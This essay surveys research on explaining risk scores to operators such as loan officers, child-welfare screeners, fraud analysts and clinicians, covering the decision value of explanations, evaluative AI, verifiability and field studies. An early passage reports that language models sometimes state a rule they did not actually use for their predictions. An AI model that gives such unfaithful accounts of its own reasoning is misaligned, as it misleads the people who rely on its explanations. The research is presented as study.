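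*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) asked language models to state the rule they were following in 20 prediction tasks, and plotted what that rule would predict. The stated rule failed to match the data in 14 tasks. In ten of these, the predictions were wrong too, so the model may have faithfully described a bad rule. The other four give the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the predictions fitted the data and the stated rule did not. The model apparently did not use the rule it gave to make those predictions.

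A score may be too inaccurate to be worth explaining. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares language models' stated reasons with SHAP values calculated for the same models, on data about bankruptcy, loan repayment and expired licences. The three small models it tested predicted these outcomes poorly. They ranked a case with the outcome above a case without it between 53% and 64% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

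The best evidence in favour of self-explanations is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests whether a language model's explanation helps another model predict what the first will do. If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is a missed payment, an observer should be better at predicting its answers in related cases. Explanations from every model tested raised the accuracy of these predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Explanations improved with model size only up to a modest level of ability, after which there was no clear trend.

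Self-explanations contain information about how a model decides, but even the best ones left nearly two thirds of the wrong guesses uncorrected. An operator who has only a chatbot's reasons can test the most important one by changing that factor in the record and asking for the risk again in several new conversations, because the answers vary. If the chatbot attributes the risk to the missed payment but gives about the same risk without it, the explanation was wrong.

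## Explanation judged by the decisions it produces

A narrative can report every factor's rank, sign and value correctly without changing an operator's decisions. If the purpose of explaining a score is to improve decisions, that narrative has achieved nothing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise holds that researchers should measure how well people decide and recover from a model's errors, not only how confident or trusting they feel. How people feel is a poor measure of how well they decide. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who felt more connected to the computer gave more correct answers (correlation 0.26) but also followed more of its wrong suggestions (0.22).

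### What an ideal reader could gain

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation as a signal, meaning anything a person can observe before choosing. To value a signal, they first specify a decision problem, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the payoff for each action in each state, and how often each signal occurs with each state. The signal's value is how much the best possible use of it would raise the average payoff.

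In the loan example with the missed payment and the nearly full credit card, suppose the lender earns 10 if the loan is repaid and loses 90 if the borrower defaults. Lending is then profitable on average when the risk of default is below 10%.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Risk of default | Average gain from lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 70% | 1% | 9 |
| Missed payment only | 10% | 5% | 5 |
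| Full card only | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| Both | 10% | 20% | −10 |

A loan officer who knows nothing about individual applicants does best by lending to everyone, which earns 6.4 per applicant on average. An officer who sees both factors and knows the risks refuses the applicants with both problems and earns 7.4. The factors are therefore worth 1.0 per applicant to an ideal reader.

Now give that second officer the Shapley values as well, 10 points for the missed payment and 9 for the card. She already refuses this applicant and already lends to the others, so she still earns 7.4. Guo and colleagues prove that this is true in general:

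$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$

Here *R* is the best average payoff anyone can get from the signals listed, *X* is the factors, *Ŷ* is the model's score and *Z* is the explanation. A program computes the explanation from the factors and the score, so an ideal reader who has both could already work out anything useful in it. By the same argument, even the score adds nothing for an ideal reader who has every factor the model uses. This reader is imaginary, because she knows exactly how often each combination of factors leads to default. The proof doesn't cover a text that adds new facts about the case, such as a test result missing from the record.

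An ideal reader might learn less from the explanation alone. Suppose the officer sees just the main reason, and "missed payment" is the main reason both for applicants with only that problem and for those with both problems. Lending to this mixed group loses money on average, so she refuses all of them and earns 6.9. The phrase by itself is worth 0.5, half of what the factors are worth. Guo and colleagues call this the independent value of an explanation. They estimated it for several methods on hospital data, where the decision was whether to order an invasive test. SHAP and LIME had less independent value than showing a similar past case, and all the methods had far less value than the full record.

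The value of the factors depends only on the decision problem, so researchers can estimate it before they write any explanation. If the best use of all the factors leads to decisions hardly better than treating everybody alike, no explanation of them will help much.

### Why a real reader may still gain

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reader who could benefit from an explanation. The first doesn't take in the whole record. A loan officer who skims twenty entries and misses the card balance might lend to an applicant with both problems, and a sentence that mentions the card would correct her. The second knows the risks but chooses inconsistently, perhaps because she is short of time. She might compare the reasons in the text with her own and follow the score if they match.

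That comparison is only as good as her own knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how the factors relate to default, or how often the model is right, couldn't judge either the score or the reasons. The text for this reader would have to include direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the score is correct.

An explanation also can't improve decisions by giving people information they already use. Guo and colleagues therefore collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how much the factors could still improve those decisions. Finally, they randomly assign people to get the explanation or not, and subtract the average payoff of those without it from the average payoff of those with it. They call this difference the behavioural value. If it is larger than the ideal reader's gain, the people without the explanation must have been doing worse than someone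 who knew only the base rate, so telling them the base rate might have helped as much.

### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments in which people classified text rather than read risk scores. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people also had an explanation.

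| Explanation of the hotel-review model | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on the words that mattered to the model | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Highlights on random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |

In the second experiment, by Bansal and others, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Each of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by at most 1 point for book reviews and lowered it by 0 to 2 points for beer reviews.

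Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well people did each task alone. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which used the same data, reports that unaided people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. On the book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the model 84%. The explanations contained almost no information about the books that people had not already used. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure, but they applied it after the results were known, so the method still needs to be tested on a new experiment.

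The result with random highlights is the hardest to credit to an explanation's content, because randomly chosen words can't reveal the model's reasons. The 7-point gain probably occurred because seeing any highlighted words persuaded people to follow a model that was much better than they were.

### When reliance rises and accuracy hardly moves

A persuasive text helps much less when the model is only moderately good. Suppose a score, turned into yes-or-no advice, is right in 70% of cases. An operator accepts right scores at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. She decides correctly when she accepts a right score or rejects a wrong one, so

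accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*)

| | *a* | *b* | Scores accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 85% | 70% | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| With the explanation | 92% | 85% | 89.9% | 68.9% |

In 1,000 cases, the operator now accepts 49 more right scores and 45 more wrong ones, a net gain of four correct decisions. A researcher who measured only reliance would report a clear success. The operator needs a bigger gap between *a* and *b*. If the text left *a* at 85% and brought *b* down to 40%, her accuracy would be 77.5%.

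*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the rate at which people follow a model's advice is, by itself, a poor guide to their accuracy. If a model is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they reject. Once people follow a model more often than it is right, following it even more lowers the highest accuracy they can reach. In the example, where 70% of the scores are right, an operator who accepts 80.5% of them could reach 89.5% accuracy by rejecting only wrong ones, but one who accepts 89.9% could reach at most 80.1%.

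Both rows of the table are below the 70% that the operator would get by accepting every score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not count accepting every score as appropriate reliance, even where it improves performance, because the person is merely complying. Mere compliance is acceptable under a strict version of the decision standard. If operators can't tell right scores from wrong ones and the score is usually right, the best explanation is whatever makes them stop overruling it, and it is then unclear why an operator is needed.

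The rates *a* and *b* also include cases where the operator would have agreed with the score anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person's first answer already matched the advice. To separate influence from agreement, researchers have to ask for an answer before showing the score.

### Evidence without a recommendation

If people ignore a system's recommendations or follow them too readily, one response is for the system to stop making them. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates this with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks current systems behave like Bluster, including those that offer the contrastive explanations he recommended earlier,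 because they give reasons for the machine's answer and against the alternatives.

His proposal, evaluative AI, begins by ruling out unlikely options. The operator then picks a hypothesis, sees the evidence for and against it, and can compare any two options, not just the one the machine rates most likely with the rest. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion, and the tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

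The argument rests on research showing that experts tend to think of a few likely options quickly and then check them. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Those who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. This supports showing people contrary evidence, though it doesn't show that they will use it when a machine provides it. Miller also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster to Prudence, but this doesn't prove that people make better decisions with Prudence.

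He limits the proposal to fairly important, infrequent decisions where the operator is accountable and has time to think. He accepts that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also suggests that the effort is worthwhile mainly for experts making high-stakes decisions. A fraud analyst with hundreds of payments to check would probably be better off with a recommendation.

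### Weighing the evidence

A tool like this needs some way to calculate how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x* is

$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$

The fraction is how common the fact is when the hypothesis is true, divided by how common it is when the hypothesis is false. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 49. A symptom that is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it has a weight of 1 (using logarithms to base 10) and changes the odds to 10 to 49, a risk of 17%. A second finding that is half as common in people with the disease has a weight of −0.3 and halves the odds, which lowers the risk to 9%.

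Unlike a Shapley value, this weight needs no baseline patient, because the comparison is always with the other hypotheses. But the weights can be added only if the findings are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. If a database recorded the first symptom twice under different names, adding both weights would give odds of 100 to 49, or 67%. Le and colleagues used a naive Bayes model, which assumes this independence, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a model can count the same evidence twice.

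The operator can correct for some of this. Le and colleagues suggest that people may decide for themselves how important each weight is. For example, a doctor who sees that dense hair in a photograph counts towards a diagnosis of skin cancer can give that weight no importance.

In a test of the approach, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 American houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence on all three price levels, also without the answer.

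| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what turned out to be true. The third group had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups, and took no longer.

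This success depends partly on how the researchers chose the houses. The model was wrong about six of the 12, so avoiding its errors was unusually valuable. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the third group's advantage would shrink, because that group also rejected more correct answers. If the model were right more than about 76% of the time, the first group would get more houses right, even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then chose the right price. The experiment also had no group that saw the answer alone, so it can't show whether the evidence was better than no explanation.

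Hiding the recommendation does not help when all the evidence points to the same wrong answer. For one house, all the evidence suggested a medium price and everyone in a follow-up study chose medium, but the true price was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, ran a test closer to reading risk scores and got a less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median, based on 20 facts such as age, education and part-time work. The evidence came from SHAP values for a logistic regression. He showed it as bars and added text written by GPT-4o because people in a pretest had found the bars hard to understand.

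| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| No help | 0.200 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 |

The last group, which represented evaluative AI, had the worst average, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Each person judged only four cases, so the scores were noisy and the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Only 57 of the group's 91 people opened the evidence on both sides every time, so Miller's worry about people ignoring the evidence seems justified. Kornowicz used SHAP values where Le and colleagues used weights of evidence, and hid the evidence until people asked for it. Either change could explain the different result.

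The scheme also suits a risk score less well than a diagnosis. A GP using an evaluative tool for Joyce Acorn would see the evidence for and against cancer but not the 31.9%. To decide on a referral, the GP has to compare a probability with the 3% threshold. Few GPs could work out that probability from a list of evidence, so hiding the number would remove the part of the tool they need most.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

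Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people decide only if it makes the answer easier to verify. In their example, a program determines whether a maze has a way out. If it outputs only "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations of predictions don't make checking easier in this way, because knowing that age counted heavily does not show whether the prediction is right.

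To support the claim, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether people with the model's help did better than both the model alone and people alone, which they call complementary performance. People achieved this in all five tasks where explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence achieved it too.

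Verification may not explain this striking pattern, because the tasks differ in many other ways. The five successes came from a maze and various forms of question answering, while the failures include nearly all the tasks that resemble risk scoring, such as lending, rearrest and sepsis. Fok and Weld also classified the explanations after the results were published, so hindsight may have influenced the classification.

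The claim is discouraging for risk scores, because a list of factors cannot confirm that Joyce has cancer. An operator can still check parts of the answer, such as whether Joyce really has difficulty swallowing and whether the record lacks something important. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. Faithfulness seems to matter for these checks, although Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to decisions. A text that misreports which entries the model used will lead the operator to check the wrong ones.

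Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help even if people can't use it to verify the model's answer. For example, a general warning that a model is unreliable doesn't verify any particular answer, but it could lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. The hotel review experiment seems to support them, since highlighting words improved people's accuracy by 10 points. But Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure, because people with help still did worse than the model alone. Both can be right, because Fok and Weld require people to beat the model, while Guo and colleagues only require them to improve.

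Checking doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, the most important factors and a short written account. Sixteen kidney doctors and obstetricians used it, and the senior ones examined the data behind the score to challenge it. The doctors reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same as at baseline. With so few doctors, the study could have missed an improvement.

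### Combining judgements by rule

Berger and colleagues avoid the problem of persuading operators by not showing them the model's advice. A person and the model judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the model's answer.

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* that of the model. If their errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer with probability

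*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the model is right. For a person who decides after seeing advice, the formula is

*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*mt*

where *t* is how often she switches to right advice that contradicts her and *f* how often she switches to wrong advice. Across ten sets of data, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted right advice in only 34% of such disagreements and wrong advice in 20%. With these rates, a person who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time would reach 75.4% by advice and 82.6% by the rule.

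The real gains were smaller. Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 existing judgements to calculate what the rule would have produced. The rule beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and beat advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from the hotel reviews, where a second person did little better than chance. One dataset concerned an actual risk score, a prediction of rearrest that was right 67% of the time.

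People and models often go wrong on the same cases, which limits how much the rule can help. When the model was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The rule was still more accurate overall because the model was right in 77% of cases. Total accuracy is not enough to justify the rule when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as a missed cancer may be compared with a needless referral.

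The comparison also somewhat favours the rule, which used a second person in a fifth to a half of cases, while the person with advice worked alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements independent. A hospital would need to compare the rule with spending the same money on second opinions for doctors who see the score.

### What the operator's accuracy leaves out

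Explanations also help people contest decisions, learn from them and hold someone responsible. Experiments on operators' accuracy don't measure these benefits. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan and given the reason "missed payment in past year" may know that she never missed one. The explanation comes too late to help the loan officer decide, but it may help the applicant get the record corrected.

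Guo and colleagues can answer much of this by choosing a different decision problem. Their framework applies wherever someone has to judge a fact they are uncertain about, and their examples include a developer trying to improve a model and an auditor looking for bias in its training data. For the applicant, the fact is whether her record contains an error, and the decision is whether to challenge the refusal. Researchers could measure how many wrong refusals people challenge when they are given reasons and when they are not. They can also measure learning by testing people after the help is removed. Buçinca and colleagues did this and found a benefit from contrastive explanations that did not appear in accuracy while people had help.

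Fok and Weld restrict their claim to decisions for a similar reason, and Miller expects explanations to remain useful for regulation and scientific discovery.

Accountability is harder to measure in terms of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues cite a warning that doctors can become "liability sinks", held responsible for errors in systems they cannot examine. Reasons that let a doctor question the score make it fairer to hold her responsible, even if she would have made the same decision without them.

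People who are refused something also have a claim to the true reason, whether or not it improves any decision. The random highlights on the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, so they were a good explanation if accuracy is the only test. But a US lender that gave applicants randomly chosen reasons would break the law, even if its loan officers made good decisions.

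## Do operators understand and use lists of factors?

When asked what they want to see with a score, most operators ask for the factors behind it. It is less clear whether the factors change what operators do. Researchers have studied this among child-protection workers, fraud analysts and hospital staff, mostly using lists or charts from SHAP and similar attribution methods.

### Screeners who wanted reasons

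Child-protection agencies in the United States received 4.3 million reports of possible abuse or neglect in 2018. Workers called screeners chose 56% of them for investigation, and investigators found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those.

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a year of work with 19 child welfare screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. A regression model used 461 factors, such as the parents' ages, past referrals and court cases, to estimate how likely the agency was to remove a child from home within two years. The screeners saw this estimate as a score from 1 to 20.

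The researchers first watched the screeners work without the score. A team spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it weighing what screeners call risk factors, such as a very young child, against protective factors, such as a trusted adult in the home. A list that sorted the model's factors the same way ought to suit them.

Three teams then reviewed real past cases with the score alone. They tended to ignore it when it disagreed with their own view, although one team looked again at a family's history because the score was higher than they expected. Another team didn't understand the score well enough to use it. In interviews afterwards, the screeners wanted to know why the model gave a particular score and how much each factor mattered.

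The researchers designed five displays to answer such questions. The screeners objected to one that showed similar past cases, because they try not to judge a family by its resemblance to another. The researchers tested the other four with 13 screeners, who completed 73 case reviews.

| Display | Reviews in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Factors in this case, with their SHAP contributions | 91.8% |
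| Factor values among past cases with the same score | 20.5% |
| What the score would be if a factor changed | 16.4% |
| The most important factors in the model overall | 0% |

The screeners very clearly preferred the list of reasons, but they reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in only 15.6% of cases. The figure was 46.4% among 12 data scientists and social scientists who tried the same task and knew nothing about screening. The screeners may have used the list as a quick summary of the family's records, which would be a real benefit, but such a summary could be produced without SHAP.

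We don't know whether the screeners' decisions improved. The factor values in the test were artificial, so there was no true outcome to compare a decision with, and no group saw the score without the displays. The artificial values may also explain why some screeners noticed that the list didn't match the written report.

The most common reason the screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score matched their intuition. When they thought the score was wrong, they tended to discount it altogether, and Zytek and colleagues saw no sign of anyone using the list of factors to correct the model's reasoning.

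### Good decisions with a bare score

Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a similar score in August 2016. They saw a number from 1 to 20, with no reasons or factor values. A software fault sent some factors to the model as zero, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

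Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because after investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The tool marked the highest-risk referrals for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Even so, screeners investigated 66% of the marked referrals, and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

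They could have done this without noticing the fault, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's own records, where it was still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list showing "past referrals: 0" for a family they knew well could have exposed the fault straight away, or could have led them to think they didn't need to open the records.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers who use the Allegheny score. The workers' reliance on the score depended partly on what they knew about a family beyond the information in the model, and partly on what they believed about the model's limitations. A worker quoted in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the GroupLens research lab's account of a related study, objected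 that a prison sentence ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. The screen didn't list the factors behind a score, so a worker with this objection couldn't tell whether an old prison sentence had affected a particular family's score.

The best evidence on how a score affects children comes from a field experiment that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county (*Better Together?*, 2026). The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. A computer randomly determined whether the team discussing a family could see a score. When a score was available, teams could choose whether to look at it, and they looked in at least 73% of cases. The score came with no explanation of why it was high or low.

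Children in the families with a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit often linked to maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This is only just statistically significant, so the true benefit could be much smaller. The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose different ones, and they didn't simply pick the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest the score led them to talk more about things the model leaves out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

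The experiment compared a score with no score, so it doesn't show whether a list of factors would have helped further or got in the way. It is some evidence that operators can use a score well without knowing the reasons for it. But the teams knew what kinds of information went into the score, and they had practised on examples that showed when not to follow it. In one, a child with no history had to be investigated because of a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Perhaps knowing what goes into a score matters more than knowing why a particular family got a 17, though nobody has tested this directly.

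### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

Fraud analysts have many more cases and less time for each. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) asked fraud analysts to review real transactions in three stages: with the data alone, then with the data and a model's score, and then with the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down the branches of a decision tree and credits each factor with the change in the score at its branch.

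The analysts were most accurate with the data alone, but also slowest. They were less accurate with the score, and adding explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. They liked LIME's explanations least, probably because these varied so little from one transaction to the next that the analysts had little reason to keep reading them.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a design closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added anything useful. Among other changes, they measured what the decisions would cost the business. Accuracy treats a missed fraud of $2,000 and a missed fraud of $10 as equal errors, and it ignores how much a shop loses by turning away a good customer. The explanations' modest advantage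 over the score alone in the first experiment may therefore have come from how that experiment chose its transactions and counted its errors.

### Doctors choosing a dose

Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must choose how much fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. There are no agreed correct doses. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's details. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses a computer program recommended, or the program's recommendation with the factors that most influenced it.

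| What the doctors also saw | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Recommended doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommended doses and important factors | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the factors did not increase its influence. The doctors spent about as long on each case with the factors (83 seconds) as without them (79 seconds), so they may not have studied the factors closely. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings were not significantly related to how closely each doctor followed the explained recommendations.

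The experiment measured how much doctors changed their doses. If the factors had led doctors to accept some good recommendations and reject some bad ones, the average change might have stayed the same, and without a correct dose to compare against, the experiment couldn't have detected the benefit. The explanation also suited the decision poorly. A doctor who would have given half as much fluid wants to know why the program recommends the larger dose, and a list of important factors doesn't explain that.

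### Cardiologists who preferred the bar chart

Heart failure patients can decompensate, meaning their condition suddenly gets much worse. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one other specialist in Germany about a prototype that estimates this risk from seven blood measurements. Each participant saw three explanations of the same patient's risk. One was a SHAP bar chart, and another was a table with three sets of altered blood values and the lower risk the model would give for each. The third was a rule that put patients in the high-risk band if they met the thresholds for both of two measurements.

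Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first. They liked that they could read it quickly, and ten said it agreed with their clinical reasoning. For example, the most important measurement was NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, as they had expected.

It's hard to know how much this agreement matters, because a chart that confirms what a cardiologist already thinks is reassuring but may not teach the cardiologist anything. Ten of the interviewees similarly complained that the rule was too simple to add much. One said a computer didn't need to restate what doctors already knew. Operators can therefore object to obvious factors as well as surprising ones.

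The interviewees had a short introduction to each explanation, saw one patient and made no decision. Their preference shows which format they would like, but not that they would notice a wrong score more often with a bar chart.

### When two lists disagree

Different attribution methods often produce different lists of factors for the same score. In Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues' *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses considered this problem, using a tool that warns of a patient's possible deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The researchers showed them two patients, each with two lists of three factors. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm and the second left it out. For the other, both lists included the vital sign but ranked it differently.

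The clinicians mostly didn't mind, as long as the alert was right. A senior nurse said a poor explanation would not be a reason to take an alert less seriously, because the staff had to find out what was wrong themselves. That is sensible when an alert's main purpose is to bring someone to the bedside. Both lists lead to the same action, and staff soon examine the patient and rely on what they find instead.

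Loan officers and fraud analysts often have nothing like a bedside examination to check a reason against, so a wrong one could go uncorrected until they decide. The researchers also chose only cases in which the alert was correct, but ward staff don't know in advance whether an alert is correct. Conflicting lists might matter much more when the alert is false and a nurse has to decide whether to dismiss it.

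### Complaints that better wording could cure

Unfamiliar units are the easiest problem to fix. One cardiologist said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and several found the chart labels unclear until the researchers explained them. A sentence such as "The NT-proBNP result raised the estimated risk by 21 percentage points compared with the average patient" would have been enough (the number is made up).

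Sometimes the score itself is the unfamiliar unit. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, a score of 20 meant a 48% chance that the agency would remove the child, and a score of 15 meant 14%. Someone who took 15 out of 20 to mean 75% would overestimate the risk more than fivefold. The percentage was in a corner of the screen, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. A sentence that begins with the percentage helps prevent this misunderstanding, which a list of factors doesn't address.

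The screeners in the *Sibyl* study disliked entries such as "Child has siblings: False". The researchers changed them to plain statements such as "Child does not have siblings". They also used the screeners' own terms, "risk factor" and "protective factor", instead of "positive" and "negative" contribution, because a positive contribution to a risk score is bad news for the family.

That last change is easy to understand but not quite accurate, because screeners take a protective factor to be something that helps keep a child safe, while in a SHAP table it is only something that lowers the score. One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a score by a lot, and couldn't imagine how this was protective. The missing dates weren't protective, and "lowered the score" would have described their effect correctly, but the screener would still have wondered why they had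 that effect.

Lists of factors need to be shortened and freed of repetition, as well as reworded. The first version of the table listed more than 400 factors, many of which had almost no effect, so the researchers cut it to ten with an option to see the rest. Some facts also appeared more than once. The model used the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no entries for age groups. For a baby, "under one year old" might add 3 points while "age" subtracted 1, which looks like a contradiction. The researchers merged such entries by adding up their contributions, so this example would become a single line, "age", with 2 points. Merging doesn't change the total, so the table is no less faithful to the model.

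Developers can avoid some of this work by choosing factors that operators already understand. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed clinicians at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests treatments for depression, panic disorder and phobias. The model grouped patients' answers into totals like those in the questionnaires the clinicians normally use, and the display showed which totals counted for and against each suggestion. Both features helped the clinicians trust the model, but only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview.

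The *Sibyl* study used a simple regression, a type of model that researchers often regard as easy to interpret. The screeners were still confused by factors with no clear bearing on a child's safety, and a simple formula doesn't help much if readers can't make sense of the factors in it.

### Complaints that need different content

A heart-failure nurse wanted the SHAP chart to include normal ranges. A designer can easily print "Potassium 5.8 (normal about 3.5 to 5)" without changing the model, but the normal range and the SHAP value use different comparisons. Of the 173 records behind the German prototype, 95 came from patients who were decompensating, so the average risk in the data was about 55%. If SHAP uses an average like that as its baseline, a patient whose NT-proBNP is far above normal but lower than in most of those records could get a bar showing that it lowered the predicted risk.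 A cardiologist who saw the normal range beside that bar would think that an abnormal result had counted in the patient's favour. The text would have to give both comparisons, for example "high for a healthy person, but lower than in most of the patients used to build the model".

Several cardiologists also cared more about whether a value was rising than about its current level, and ten of the 14 clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. The German model used single blood results, so a narrative that explained its score by saying that NT-proBNP was rising would be false. The designers could show the trend separately or build a new model that includes it.

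Operators also complain about factors that nobody can change. Intensive-care staff already know that patients who stay longer are at greater risk, and an explanation that cites length of stay doesn't suggest any action. The Colorado screeners had hoped to learn what could be changed to reduce a child's risk, but the model contains no information about what causes harm.

The table of altered blood values in the study by Haas and colleagues came closer to suggesting actions, which worried some cardiologists. One pointed out that a doctor might wrongly give a transfusion because the table linked higher haemoglobin to lower risk. The one internist in the study noted that doctors can't change NT-proBNP directly. One set of values included a sodium level of 155, which is dangerously high, though a cardiologist exaggerated in calling it "incompatible with life". Six people also misread the three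 sets of values as measurements taken over time. A clear heading would prevent that misreading, and a warning that the table is not treatment advice might prevent errors like the transfusion. To help a doctor decide what to do, the explanation also needs evidence about which treatments work, which has to come from outside the model.

A factor that nobody can change may still be worth listing, because an operator can check it. For example, a screener can check whether the number of past reports about a family is right.

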